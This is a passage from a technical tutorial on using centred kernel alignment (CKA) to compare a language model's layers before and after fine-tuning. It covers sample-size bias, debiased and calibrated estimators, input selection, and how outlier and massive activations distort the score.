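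The table shows the standard score to expect from unrelated representations. The last column gives the typical size of the debiased score, explained below, for the same inputs.

| Inputs | 768 random features | 4,096 random features | Participation ratio of 50 | Debiased score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 290 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.17 | ±0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.05 | ±0.001 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.005 | ±0.0001 |

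Effective dimension differs from layer to layer, so the chance score does too. With 290 inputs, the chance score is 0.02 for a layer with a participation ratio of 5 and 0.28 for one with a ratio of 80. A depth profile computed from a small sample can therefore partly reflect each layer's effective dimension instead of how much the layer changed.

An anchor and its fine-tuned version are related, and for them the bias hides change. Suppose that the centred activation vectors all have similar lengths, and that both checkpoints have the same effective dimension $\gamma$, as measured on a very large sample. If $c$ is the score that unlimited inputs would give, the standard score from $n$ inputs is roughly

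$$\frac{n\,c+\gamma}{n+\gamma}.$$

The measured score is a weighted average of the true score and 1. With 290 inputs and an effective dimension of 100, a true score of 0.95 is measured as 0.96, and a true score of 0.50 as 0.63. The bias is largest for the layers that changed most, so it flattens the depth profile.

### The debiased and minibatch estimates

The diagonal causes the bias, so the correction removes it. The usual method is an estimator of HSIC that Song and colleagues published in 2012. If $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ are the two Gram matrices with their diagonals set to zero, the estimator is

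$$\text{HSIC}_1(K,L)=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\text{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L)+\frac{(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf 1\right].$$

The first term is the sum of the products of matching off-diagonal entries. The other two terms do the centring, using only sums over off-diagonal entries. The formula needs at least four inputs. Debiased CKA uses $\text{HSIC}_1$ in place of all three HSIC terms in the CKA formula.

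An equivalent method centres each table differently. It takes each off-diagonal entry, subtracts the sum of its row and the sum of its column, each divided by $n-2$, and then adds the sum of the whole table divided by $(n-1)(n-2)$. The diagonal stays at zero. Debiased CKA is the cosine between two tables centred this way.

This cosine, the debiased CKA, ranges from −1 to 1. Standard linear HSIC can't be negative because it is a sum of squares, but it can be once the diagonal is removed. Shi and colleagues show that the debiased score has a mean of zero under shuffling, so some scores for unrelated data must be negative. They also show that its mean square is $2/(n(n-3))$. With 290 inputs, its typical size is therefore 0.005, so a score of −0.004 can't be distinguished from zero and doesn't mean that fine-tuning has reversed the geometry.

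Debiasing doesn't make a tiny sample informative. In the earlier example of four inputs with one feature stretched threefold, the standard score was 0.78, but the debiased score is exactly 1. The corrected centring leaves only two independent numbers in each four-input table, and the two tables happen to be proportional.

Debiased CKA also retains some bias. Each HSIC term is correct on average, but CKA divides one term by the square root of the product of two others, and the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) show in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* that this bias shrinks in proportion to $1/k$ if each HSIC term is averaged over $k$ independent trials. The bias was small in their simulations.

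Xiong and colleagues, who proved that every estimator of CKA has some bias, avoid the ratio with a distance:

$$\text{CKD}^2=\text{HSIC}(K,K)+\text{HSIC}(L,L)-2\,\text{HSIC}(K,L).$$

The squared distance has an unbiased estimator but isn't invariant to scale. If fine-tuning doubled every activation, the distance would be large while CKA stayed at 1.

Debiasing also makes it possible to work in batches. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* averages each HSIC term over $k$ minibatches and divides once at the end:

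$$\text{CKA}_{\text{minibatch}}=\frac{\frac1k\sum_i \text{HSIC}_1(K_i,L_i)}{\sqrt{\frac1k\sum_i \text{HSIC}_1(K_i,K_i)}\;\sqrt{\frac1k\sum_i \text{HSIC}_1(L_i,L_i)}} .$$

The researchers used batches of 256 images and went through the test set ten times, drawing without replacement within each pass. They prove that the result converges to the value for the whole dataset treated as a single batch. The standard estimator would not converge to that value, because averaging over more batches would not remove the bias of a 256-input sample. For unrelated random representations with 4,096 features, that bias would give a score of about 0.94. The averaging also has to come before the CKA score is computed, because averaging the scores of separate batches would keep the ratio bias of a small sample.

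### Random and shuffled controls

A control repeats the calculation on data that have no real relationship. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures* used two controls when comparing the activations of two convolutional image networks with brain responses to the same images, recorded with fMRI for 720 images and MEG for 1,854. For the random control, the researchers replaced the brain data with a same-shaped matrix of random numbers. For the shuffled control, they permuted the rows of the brain data, so that the network's activations for one image were paired with the brain's response to another.

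Standard CKA was high for the random numbers. It was only slightly higher for the correctly ordered fMRI data than for the shuffled fMRI data, and for the MEG data the two scores were equal. Standard CKA also rose through the layers of both networks, both with correctly ordered rows and with shuffled rows. Without the shuffled control, a reader could easily have mistaken that trend for a finding. Debiased CKA was zero for the random numbers and the shuffled data, and positive only for the correctly ordered fMRI data. Only debiased CKA showed a pattern known from earlier work, in which early visual areas resemble early network layers and later areas resemble later layers.

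Shuffled brain data scored differently from random numbers, so the researchers suggest that standard CKA partly measures a general structure in brain responses. A simpler explanation, based on the formula from Shi and colleagues, is that shuffling preserves a representation's effective dimension, whereas independent random numbers have a much higher one and so a higher chance score. The shuffled control therefore suits fine-tuning studies better, since it gives the chance score for the activations being compared.

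In *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, Armenta (2026) ran the shuffled control on the last hidden layers of three image networks, using debiased CKA and 2,048 inputs. The scores ranged from 0.00002 to 0.0005, consistent with the theoretical typical size of 0.0007. Armenta also compared each trained network with an untrained one of the same design, keeping the rows in order, and got scores between 0.01 and 0.06. This comparison tests how much similarity comes merely from sharing an architecture and inputs, which shuffling can't show.

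Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, turn the shuffled scores into a threshold. They shuffle the rows 200 times, pool the resulting scores with the observed one, and take the value below which about 95% of the pool lies. If this threshold is $\tau$ and the observed score is $s$, the calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

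A perfect match still scores 1, and anything at or below the threshold scores 0. The p-value is one plus the number of shuffled scores at least as high as the observed score, all divided by 201. In simulations with independent data, no more than about 5% of pairs passed the threshold, as intended. The calibrated scores also closely matched those from the analytic correction for CKA.

Calibration can distort a comparison if the researcher has already picked the best layer. Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of vision and language models and took the highest score over all pairs of layers for both the real data and each shuffling. After calibration, the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. They concluded that the models' overall geometry showed little sign of converging.

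Shi and colleagues object that the layers with the highest effective dimension tend to set the threshold for a maximum, and these may not be the layers that agree best. For the LLaMA-1 family, calibrating the maximum changed the size trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When they fixed the layer in advance, at mid depth or at the final layer, the trend kept its sign. The calibration may therefore have caused the loss of the trend, and convergence remains an open question. A fine-tuning study can avoid the problem by comparing each layer with its own earlier state and reporting every layer.

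The shuffled control has a more basic limit in fine-tuning studies. Its null hypothesis is that the two representations are unrelated, and the test nearly always rejects this because the fine-tuned layer began as a copy of the anchor's. A tiny p-value therefore doesn't show whether the layer changed. The control is useful for estimating the score that unrelated representations would get. If shuffled rows score 0.28, a standard CKA score of 0.30 means that almost none of the original arrangement is left, but if they score 0.01, the same score means that a fair amount is left.

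### Sampling features as well as inputs

Neuroscientists record from a small fraction of the neurons in a brain area, so their columns are a sample as well as their rows. Chun and colleagues show that this makes debiased CKA too low. If a study samples $Q_a$ neurons from one system and $Q_b$ from the other, and their effective dimensions are $\gamma_a$ and $\gamma_b$, the expected score is approximately the true score multiplied by

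$$\sqrt{\frac{Q_a}{Q_a+\gamma_a-1}}\;\sqrt{\frac{Q_b}{Q_b+\gamma_b-1}}\,.$$

With an effective dimension of 300 and 200 sampled neurons on each side, two perfectly aligned systems score about 0.40 instead of 1. The error comes from the denominator, which compares each system's Gram matrix with itself and therefore includes terms that compare a sampled neuron with itself. The numerator avoids this problem because it compares two independent samples of neurons. Chun and colleagues correct the denominator by leaving out the terms in which the same neuron appears twice.

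A researcher with access to a language model's weights can record every feature in a layer, so this correction is usually unnecessary. It matters if the researcher keeps only a few hundred of 4,096 features to save memory. Choosing different random features from the anchor and the fine-tuned model would lower the score, as in the brain recordings. If the researcher chose the same features from both, matching neurons would also appear in the numerator, which would break the formula's assumption of independent samples. Keeping all the features and working in minibatches avoids both problems.

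### How the choice of inputs changes the answer

*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* computed CKA for every pair among 64 vision models on each of 23 image datasets, then measured how well the scores on one dataset correlated with those on another. Scores varied little between datasets for pairs with a very high or very low average, and most for pairs in the middle of the range. Similarities among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, were more consistent across datasets than similarities among models trained on labels or captions.

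These were different general-purpose models, not checkpoints of a single one, so the result may not carry over directly to fine-tuning. But it is a good reason to distrust a middling score from one dataset. The link between CKA and differences in task performance also varied, and was strongest on datasets from a single domain and weak on specialised ones such as medical images.

A dataset with many categories can hide differences in how two networks represent inputs within each category. *Dogs aren't Cars* (2026) argues that on such a dataset, CKA mostly measures whether both networks separate the categories, which any competent classifier does. In its comparison of vision models, CKA was highest between the models with the lowest capacity. The paper interprets this as a sign that small models have little room for anything beyond the category structure. When all the inputs were images of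 dog breeds, the shared category signal disappeared and differences between architectures became visible.

This effect can be large. Suppose a dataset has ten categories whose arrangement is the same in both checkpoints. Differences between categories account for half of the variance, spread evenly over nine directions. The other half comes from differences between inputs in the same category. It is spread evenly over 90 directions, and fine-tuning changes it completely. With enough inputs, CKA is 0.91 on the mixed dataset and close to zero on any single category.

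Real networks needn't behave this way. Kornblith and colleagues reported that, for their image classifiers, scores within a class were similar to scores for all classes together. A single-category set complements a mixed set but can't replace it, because centring removes any shift that the whole category shares, as in the example of the airplanes moved among the trucks.

Similarity among the raw inputs can also raise the score. Two nearly identical photographs produce similar activations in the early layers of almost any network, so two unrelated networks can agree simply because both preserve the similarities already present in the images. Cui, Kumar and colleagues, in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022), correct for this by computing a Gram matrix $K_0$ from the raw inputs and subtracting the part of each layer's Gram matrix that it predicts:

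$$dK=K-\hat\alpha K_0,\qquad \hat\alpha=\frac{\langle K_0,K\rangle}{\langle K_0,K_0\rangle}.$$

Here $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ multiplies the matching entries of two tables and adds the products. The subtraction can leave negative eigenvalues, which a valid Gram matrix can't have, so the method sets them to zero and rescales the rest before computing CKA. Rotation and uniform scaling still don't affect the corrected score.

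Cui and colleagues demonstrated the correction on the first layer of ResNet-18, a standard image network, using 20 images. They made two random networks by adding strong noise to every pre-trained weight. The CKA between these two networks was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between the pre-trained network and a fine-tuned version of it. After the correction, the random pair scored 0.43 and the pre-trained and fine-tuned pair scored 0.72, which is the order one would expect. But with only 20 images, sample-size bias may have contributed to both original scores, and the demonstration doesn't separate that bias from the effect of the inputs.

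A larger test used the CIFAR-10 test images to measure the similarity within 50 pairs of random networks and 50 pairs of trained ones. In each trained pair, one network was trained on ImageNet and the other on CIFAR-10. Averaged over the network's eight blocks, 24% of the trained pairs scored clearly higher than the random pairs with standard CKA, and 50% did with the corrected version. In the third and fourth blocks, every trained pair scored clearly higher with the corrected version, but none did with standard CKA. In the last four blocks, none did with either version, perhaps because the two datasets contain different classes and the late layers really differ.

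The correction changes what the score measures. If fine-tuning only made a layer preserve the inputs' own similarities more or less strongly, the subtraction would remove that change and the corrected score would stay at 1, even though later layers might depend on the change. It is therefore best to report the corrected score alongside ordinary CKA rather than in place of it. For text, a researcher must also decide what counts as the raw input, since words have no pixel values. The anchor's token embeddings, the vectors that enter its first layer, are one reasonable choice.

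### Turning text into rows

The rule for turning a language model's token vectors into rows affects which changes CKA can detect. In a model that reads from left to right, only the last token's vector can depend on the whole text. The model also uses this vector to predict the next token, so it is a natural choice if fine-tuning was meant to change the model's answers. However, the last-token vectors of texts that end in a full stop and those of texts that end in a question mark may form two groups that act like categories.

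Mean pooling averages the vectors of all the tokens in a text. Gröger and colleagues used it for their language models, with 1,024 captions as inputs. It gives a broad summary of each text but dilutes local changes. If fine-tuning changes only the last of 100 token vectors, the average changes by a hundredth as much. The average should leave out padding, the filler tokens that make texts in a batch equally long. A few tokens with extreme activations can also dominate the average, a problem of scale that the next section covers.

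Using every token gives many rows from few texts. For example, 500 texts of 200 tokens each give 100,000 rows. But tokens from one text share a topic and a context, so these rows carry less information than 100,000 independent ones. Debiasing doesn't solve this, because it removes only each row's comparison with itself, not the comparisons between neighbouring tokens. Gröger and colleagues note that their permutation test assumes interchangeable rows, and that grouped data need restricted shuffles that preserve the groups. For text, that means shuffling whole texts of equal length and keeping each text's tokens together.

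Frequent words cause a related problem. In the early layers of both the anchor and the fine-tuned model, different occurrences of "the" are likely to have similar vectors. Token identity can then keep CKA high even if the representation of context changes, as categories can in a broad image dataset. Drawing one random token from each text reduces the dependence between rows, and comparing different occurrences of the same word removes the effect of token identity.

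Both checkpoints must receive exactly the same tokens, including the prompt template (the fixed wording around each text), even if the developers fine-tuned the model on chat-formatted text and the anchor never saw that format. Mixing templates within one input set creates artificial groups. If half of the texts ask for a summary and half for a translation, the difference between the two requests may dominate both Gram matrices and raise the score. It is safer to run all the texts through each template and compute a separate score for each template. A change that appears under only one template is probably specific to that format.

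Text from the fine-tuning domain shows how the model now represents the kind of material it was trained on, and general text shows whether the change spread further. Results can differ between the two, much as the translation models described earlier stayed similar on the source text but diverged on the target text. Narrow training can also leave traces in a model's representations of general text, as it did in the financial-advice model, although that trace was an average shift, which CKA ignores. The in-domain texts should be ones the model didn't see during fine-tuning, because a change on memorised examples may not extend to new ones.

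### A procedure for choosing and testing inputs

Researchers should choose several input sets before computing any scores and use the same sets for every checkpoint. For a fine-tuned language model, a sensible selection is unseen text from the training domain, general text, and a narrow set on a single topic. They should record the texts, the template, and the rule for turning tokens into rows. They should also report each set separately, because pooling the sets makes the source of each text another category that can affect the score.

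The next step is to compute the standard and debiased scores on increasing numbers of texts, such as 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000. For a layer with an effective dimension of 100 and a true score of 0.50, the standard score should be about 0.64, 0.58, 0.55 and 0.52 at these sizes, while the debiased score should stay near 0.50. If the debiased score is still changing at the largest size, the set is too small for how varied its texts are. For linear CKA on ImageNet, 10,000 images were enough, but a narrow set of texts may need far fewer inputs.

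The scores also need confidence intervals. The usual method is the bootstrap, which redraws the inputs many times with replacement and measures how much the score varies. However, this brings back the bias that debiased CKA removes. A redrawn sample of $n$ inputs contains repeats, so its Gram matrix has on average $n-1$ off-diagonal entries that compare an input with its own copy. That is almost as many self-comparisons as debiasing removed from the diagonal. The code should also leave out the entries that compare repeated inputs.

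Drawing random halves of the inputs without replacement is a simpler alternative. For a score that behaves roughly like an average, the spread across the halves approximates the sampling error of the full set. If every token is a row, each half should consist of whole texts. Using the same draws for all layers also gives an interval for the difference between two layers.

Xiong and colleagues recommend bootstrapping their distance by resampling inputs and neurons together, but resampling only the inputs is enough when the researcher has recorded every feature. They also warn that the bootstrap becomes unreliable when the distance is close to zero, as it is likely to be in early layers that fine-tuning barely changed.

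An interval covers only the source of variation that the researcher resampled. Armenta's intervals, for example, came from 50 random rescalings of each network's neurons with the images held fixed, and he notes that they don't show how the scores would change on other images. Similarly, an interval from resampled texts doesn't cover texts from a different domain or the variation between repeated fine-tuning runs.

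The last step is to shuffle the rows of one checkpoint about 200 times, applying each shuffle to every layer, and plot each layer's average shuffled score below the depth profile. With the standard estimate, this average is the layer's chance score. With the debiased estimate, it should be almost exactly zero, and an average clearly above zero usually means the code has a mistake, such as failing to remove a diagonal.

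## Handling scale, outliers and dominant directions

Linear CKA weights directions by their variance, so a few very large activations can determine the score. Most language models contain such activations. They push the score towards 0 if only one checkpoint has them and towards 1 if both do. Both effects hide how fine-tuning changed the rest of the representation.

### Even and uneven growth

Uniform growth doesn't change CKA, and changes in low-variance directions barely affect it, but uneven growth can lower it sharply. If a layer has equal variance in 100 directions and fine-tuning stretches only one of them sevenfold, the variance in that direction grows 49-fold and CKA falls to 0.30.

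Uniform growth is easy to report separately, as the ratio of average row lengths before and after fine-tuning. The other two effects are harder to handle because the score combines them.

Uneven growth seems to happen in practice. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) counted the features with unusually high variance in eight small language models, before and after fine-tuning. In BERT, the count rose from 2 to 62, and the average variance of the highest-variance feature rose about 49-fold, from 0.10 to 4.87. In GPT-2, the count rose only from 6 to 8, but the largest variance rose from 619 to 3,512. In Pythia-160M, the count fell from 35 to 27, and the largest variance fell by more than two thirds. These figures don't show how much the ordinary features grew, so they can't be converted into CKA scores. But a low score for a fine-tuned BERT could come largely from a few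 features that grew.

### Moving a few inputs

Outliers can also be inputs. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens to linear CKA when some inputs move and the others stay where they are. Let $X$ be a centred representation of $n$ inputs. A subset $S$, which makes up a fraction $\rho$ of the inputs, stays in place. Every other input moves a distance $c$ in the direction of a unit vector $\mathbf v$. If $Y_c$ is the result, then

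$$\lim_{c\to\infty}\text{CKA}(X,Y_c)=\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\big\|\text{mean}_{x\in S}\,x\big\|^2}{\text{mean}_{x\in X}\|x\|^2}\cdot\sqrt{\text{PR}_X}.$$

The first factor depends only on how many inputs stayed. The second factor is the squared distance between the subset's average and the overall average, divided by the average squared length of a row. It is large if $S$ was already a distinct group and close to zero if $S$ was a random sample. $\text{PR}_X$ is the participation ratio, the estimate of effective dimension from the previous section.

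The limit contains neither $c$ nor $\mathbf v$. To see why, let $\mathbf z$ be a list with 1 for each input that moved and 0 for each that stayed, centred so that it averages zero. As $c$ grows, the Gram matrix of $Y_c$ approaches $c^2\mathbf z\mathbf z^\top$, a table that records only which inputs moved. CKA cancels the factor $c^2$, so the score becomes

$$\frac{\mathbf z^\top K\mathbf z}{\|\mathbf z\|^2\,\|K\|_F},\qquad K=XX^\top,$$

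which is the share of the original geometry that happens to lie along the split between moved and unmoved inputs. Substituting $\|\mathbf z\|^2=n\rho(1-\rho)$ and writing $\|K\|_F$ in terms of the participation ratio gives the theorem.

A single outlier among 1,000 inputs is a special case. After centring, moving the other 999 representations together is the same as moving the outlier in the opposite direction, so $S$ can be the outlier alone. The first factor is then 1/999. The second is 1 if the outlier's original length was average, and the third is 10 if the effective dimension is 100. The limiting CKA is therefore 10/999, or about 0.01, even though the other 999 representations have not changed.

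The outlier has to move a long way for this to happen. In the same example, if the outlier moves in a direction in which the inputs did not previously vary, CKA is still 0.996 after a move of three times the typical row length. CKA falls to 0.71 at ten times, 0.12 at thirty times and 0.02 at a hundred times. As a rule of thumb, one outlier starts to dominate when it is about $\sqrt n/\text{PR}^{1/4}$ times as long as a typical row, which is 10 times for 1,000 inputs and 32 times for 10,000.

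Debiased CKA, which the theorem doesn't cover, gives some protection against a single outlier. It removes the diagonal, which contains the outlier's large dot product with itself. If nothing else varies in the direction of the move, the off-diagonal entries are unaffected after centring and the debiased score stays at exactly 1. But if two inputs move together, their dot product with each other is off the diagonal and grows with $c^2$, so debiased CKA falls as well.

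Such a shift can leave a later layer's output unchanged. A neuron in the next layer computes the dot product of its weights $\mathbf w$ with the incoming vector, and $\mathbf w^\top(x+c\mathbf v)=\mathbf w^\top x+c\,\mathbf w^\top\mathbf v$. If every neuron's weights are perpendicular to $\mathbf v$, the last term is zero and the network's output doesn't change. This argument applies less exactly to transformers because they usually rescale each token's vector to a standard size before the next block processes it. A large shift therefore shrinks the token's other features even if no neuron responds to the shift itself.

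Davari and colleagues tested the theorem on two sets of 10,000 random points, each filling a cube in 1,000 dimensions, with the second cube just beside the first. They then moved the second cube away. Every point kept its position relative to the others in its own cube, but linear CKA between the original and shifted points quickly fell below 0.2. The theorem gives a limit of about 0.11 for these cubes. They also moved the representations of one class of images in an image classifier's last hidden layer, in a direction that did not cross class boundaries. CKA fell towards zero, although a single linear classifier still labelled more than 90% of the images correctly in both versions.

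The low score is still correct, because the distance between the groups did change and CKA measures distances. But a user would be badly mistaken to read 0.1 as "almost nothing is left of the original representation".

### Images that dominated whole networks

Outlying inputs that no one had yet identified affected published CKA results. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* found that in large image networks, long runs of consecutive layers scored close to 1 with one another. These runs appeared as bright blocks in heatmaps of CKA between all pairs of layers. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) traced the blocks to a small group of test images.

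Most images' activations had small projections onto the layer's first principal component, but some projections were orders of magnitude larger than the median, and the same images had the large projections throughout the block. In one training run of a 164-layer network, these images had blue backgrounds, and in another run they had white ones. Plain blue images produced even larger activations in the network from the first run, but plain white images did not.

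When the researchers left out the 10% most dominant images, the blocks of high CKA scores disappeared in all three training runs, and in one run leaving out 1% was enough. When the first principal component accounts for nearly all the variance in two layers, CKA reduces to the squared cosine between their first components, so the high scores mostly meant that the same images were extreme in both layers. The blocks appeared even though the researchers computed CKA from debiased HSIC terms, so debiasing evidently does not help when the outliers form a group.

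The blocks appeared early in training, but the set of dominant images kept changing substantially, so CKA between two checkpoints could fall because different images had become extreme. Nguyen and colleagues also found that transfer learning can reduce the block structure, so a fine-tuned image network may have less of this problem than one trained from random weights.

### Very large activations in transformers

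Language models have a more regular version of the same problem. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied massive activations, which are single activations larger than 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median size in their layer. In LLaMA2-7B, a model with 4,096 features per token, the largest was about 2,600, compared with a median of 0.2. At most four of the roughly 40,000 activations for a short sentence were massive. They appeared in the same two features, 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break.

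Massive activations emerge suddenly. In LLaMA2-7B, they first appear after layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also traces them to a single layer, and finds that once formed they keep a stable direction and make the representations less diverse. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies the trigger as one feature of the token's vector as it enters a particular feed-forward block. Once that feature passes a threshold, the block outputs massive activations. A small change in weights could therefore, in principle, switch massive activations on or off for some tokens and cause a large drop in CKA.

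The values of massive activations hardly depend on the text. When Sun and colleagues set these activations in LLaMA2-7B to their average values, accuracy on a group of standard tests stayed at 68.9%. Setting them to zero instead reduced accuracy to 36.8%, and the model could no longer predict text. The model needs these activations as constants, but they are uninformative about how it represents one text compared with another.

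Outlier dimensions are features with extreme values for most tokens, whereas massive activations occur at only a few tokens. Sun and colleagues found 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which were features with massive activations. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found that outlier dimensions in the last layer help models predict frequent words. *BERT Busters* (2021) disabled the weights for a few outlier dimensions, fewer than 0.001% of the model's weights, and the model's predictions became much worse. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen weights had almost no effect.

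If an outlier dimension has about the same large value for every token, subtracting the column mean removes that shared value, so only the dimension's variation affects CKA. But centring doesn't remove a massive activation, because most tokens don't have it.

The size of the problem varies widely between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In models with activations this large in their middle layers, just one or two components accounted for 50–90% of the variance there. The largest activations in Llama-3-8B reached only 30–40, and in models of this kind it took hundreds of components to account for that much variance. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a milder concentration, with the largest feature carrying about 9% of the variance on average and the top five about 19%. Even 9% matters, because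 CKA squares the variances. If the other 91% is spread evenly over 100 directions, the large direction gets about half the total weight.

### When both checkpoints share the outliers

Suppose a researcher runs 500 texts of 200 tokens each through the anchor and the fine-tuned model, and uses every token as a row. The first token of each text has a vector ten times as long as the others and nearly the same in every text. Fine-tuning has completely rearranged the vectors of all the other tokens, which have an effective dimension of 100. CKA is still 0.96, because both Gram matrices mostly reflect which tokens come first. In LLaMA2-7B the first token's vector has a length of about 3,000, perhaps a hundred times that of an ordinary one, and with that ratio the score in this example would be above 0.9999.

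Fine-tuning often leaves massive activations where they were. Sun and colleagues found them at the same kinds of token in LLaMA2-7B and in its chat-tuned version. For pairs like this, a CKA score is more likely to be too high than too low.

*LastOPD* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest recent evidence of such inflation in language models. Before the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base to imitate the larger Qwen3-4B, the middle layers of the two models had a CKA of 0.99, even though the small model scored 24.5 on a test of competition mathematics and the large one 82.9. A few dimensions with very large values dominated the CKA. Masking these dimensions brought the most similar layers closer to the same relative depth in the two models, and the CKA between the last layers was then only 0.38. Masking also lowered a second measure, the cosine similarity after a projection between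 the models, from 0.88 to 0.29.

Those two models differ in size, so neither is a fine-tuned version of the other. Yang and colleagues also compared two models with the same lineage and architecture, R1-Distill-1.5B and JustRL-1.5B, and found a CKA of 0.983 between matching layers, compared with 0.684 for the models of different sizes. The high score may reflect geometry that further training preserved. But all five models in the study had massive activations, so some of the score may also come from shared outliers. There is still little published evidence on how much outliers inflate CKA between a base model and its own fine-tuned version. Anyone with both sets of weights could easily test this by computing CKA with and without the outliers.

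### First tokens and special tokens

The first token's activations are extreme because of its position, whatever the token is. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) placed every token in LLaMA 2 7B's vocabulary at the start of a text, and 31,887 of the 32,000 produced massive activations. In a left-to-right model, the first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear transformation to it whatever the prompt. Later tokens then attend heavily to it, a pattern called an attention sink. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) describes the first token as acting like a bias, a constant the model adds regardless of content.

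Dropping the first position doesn't always remove the problem. In Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-70B, Sun and colleagues also found massive activations at other delimiters and at words such as "and" and "of". *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a token repeated many times can acquire the same very long vector as the first token, through the same neurons. Finding extreme tokens by vector length is therefore safer than relying on position alone. If a token is extreme in either checkpoint, the researcher should drop it from both so that the rows still match.

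Averaging the token vectors of each text can make these outliers vary with text length. If the first token's vector has a norm of 3,000, it contributes a vector of norm 60 to the average of a 50-token text and 15 to that of a 200-token text. That difference of 45 may well be larger than the differences due to content. CKA between the two checkpoints would then be high mainly because the averages in both vary with text length. If all the texts had the same number of tokens, the first token's contribution would be nearly constant and centring would remove most of it.

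Last-token vectors can have a similar problem. In LLaMA2-7B, the vector at the first full stop in a text is extreme, but those at later full stops are not. A one-sentence text ends on its first full stop, so its last-token vector is extreme, while that of a two-sentence text is not. A dataset containing both kinds of text therefore splits by sentence count, regardless of meaning.

Special tokens can also produce a misleadingly low score. *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) used CKA between each layer's input and output to decide which layers to fine-tune, assuming that a low score marks an important layer. In RoBERTa and similar models, each row of the matrix was one text's vector for the classification token, which starts every text. At the input of the first layer, this token has the same vector in every text, so centring turned the matrix into zeros. CKA is undefined for such a matrix,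 but the calculation returned a score near zero, which made the first layer appear to be among the most important. Including or excluding that layer when fine-tuning changed the results by less than 0.2 percentage points on average.

Special tokens still matter, because they receive much of the model's attention and a classifier may use nothing else. Changes at these tokens are better analysed separately from those at ordinary tokens, for example by tracking the length and direction of the average first-token vector at each checkpoint.

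### Remedies for outlying inputs

An outlying input is an extreme row of the activation matrix, and a dominant feature is an extreme column. Most remedies work well for only one of these problems.

Dropping the extreme rows is the simplest option and leaves the meaning of CKA unchanged for the remaining inputs. However, it requires choosing a cut-off, and the score no longer covers the dropped inputs. This is a small loss when those inputs are first tokens, but it may be a larger one when they are ordinary texts, since the texts that moved furthest could be the ones fine-tuning was meant to affect.

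An RBF kernel limits the influence of a single outlier, because a distant input has a similarity near zero with every other input, but not the influence of a group of outliers. In the test with two cubes, Davari and colleagues found that RBF CKA also fell sharply at ordinary bandwidths. The score stayed the same only at a bandwidth of 0.2 times the median distance, where the kernel compares little more than close neighbours. Nguyen and colleagues found that every kernel they tried was sensitive to the dominant images, although the linear kernel produced the strongest blocks.

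Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025), in *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, replace the kernel with one that keeps only each input's similarities to its $k$ nearest neighbours and rescales them so that every row of the table has the same total. A lone outlier then has no more influence than any other input. When they moved two clouds of points apart, as in the test with cubes, their score settled at a constant value while CKA kept falling. In an image network trained on CIFAR-10, the blocks became faint and disappeared in the later layers.

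On a benchmark with six kinds of test, the neighbour-based score, which is robust to outliers, had the best average rank for vision models, but ordinary CKA clearly did best for language models. Islam and colleagues tested only two language models, BERT and ALBERT, so this is weak evidence about larger ones. A neighbour-based measure is also likely to miss a rearrangement of whole clusters that leaves each cluster intact.

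In *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026) compare representations using only the order of the distances between inputs. Their triplet index is the fraction of triplets (A, B, C) in which the same input, B or C, is closer to A in both representations. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0.5 for unrelated representations, regardless of the number of inputs or features. Their quadruplet index instead checks whether the same one of two separate pairs of inputs is closer together in both representations.

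A robustness test displaced 2% of the inputs by increasing distances and compared the result with the original. It was run on 1,000 random points in 50 dimensions and on 10,000 image representations from a vision transformer. CKA and two measures based on nearest neighbours fell almost to zero in both cases. The triplet index stayed near 0.94 for the random points, which is about the lowest value it could take, because 94% of triplets contain none of the displaced points and so can't change.

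Computing the index exactly for $n$ inputs takes time proportional to $n^2\log n$. Random sampling is much faster because about 18,500 triplets are enough to estimate the score to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, regardless of $n$.

Soares and colleagues treat a score near 1 as correct in their test because 98% of the inputs are unchanged. For fine-tuning, whether that score is correct depends on which inputs make up the other 2%. If they are corrupted or are first tokens, the user wants a stable score. But if they are the only medical questions in a general set, and the model has been fine-tuned on medicine, their displacement is the change the user wants to detect, and the triplet index would barely show it.

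The triplet index can also miss changes of scale within a group. For example, suppose four inputs lie on a line at 0, 1, 1,000 and 1,002. Moving the last one to 1,001 halves the distance within the second pair, but the order of each input's neighbours doesn't change, so the triplet index remains 1. The quadruplet index falls to 1/3 because the distances within the two pairs were different and are now equal.

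### Remedies for dominant features

Neighbour-based and ordinal measures do little to limit the effect of a feature that varies far more than the others. That feature largely determines which inputs are close together and how the distances between them rank, so the user has to change the features themselves to reduce its influence.

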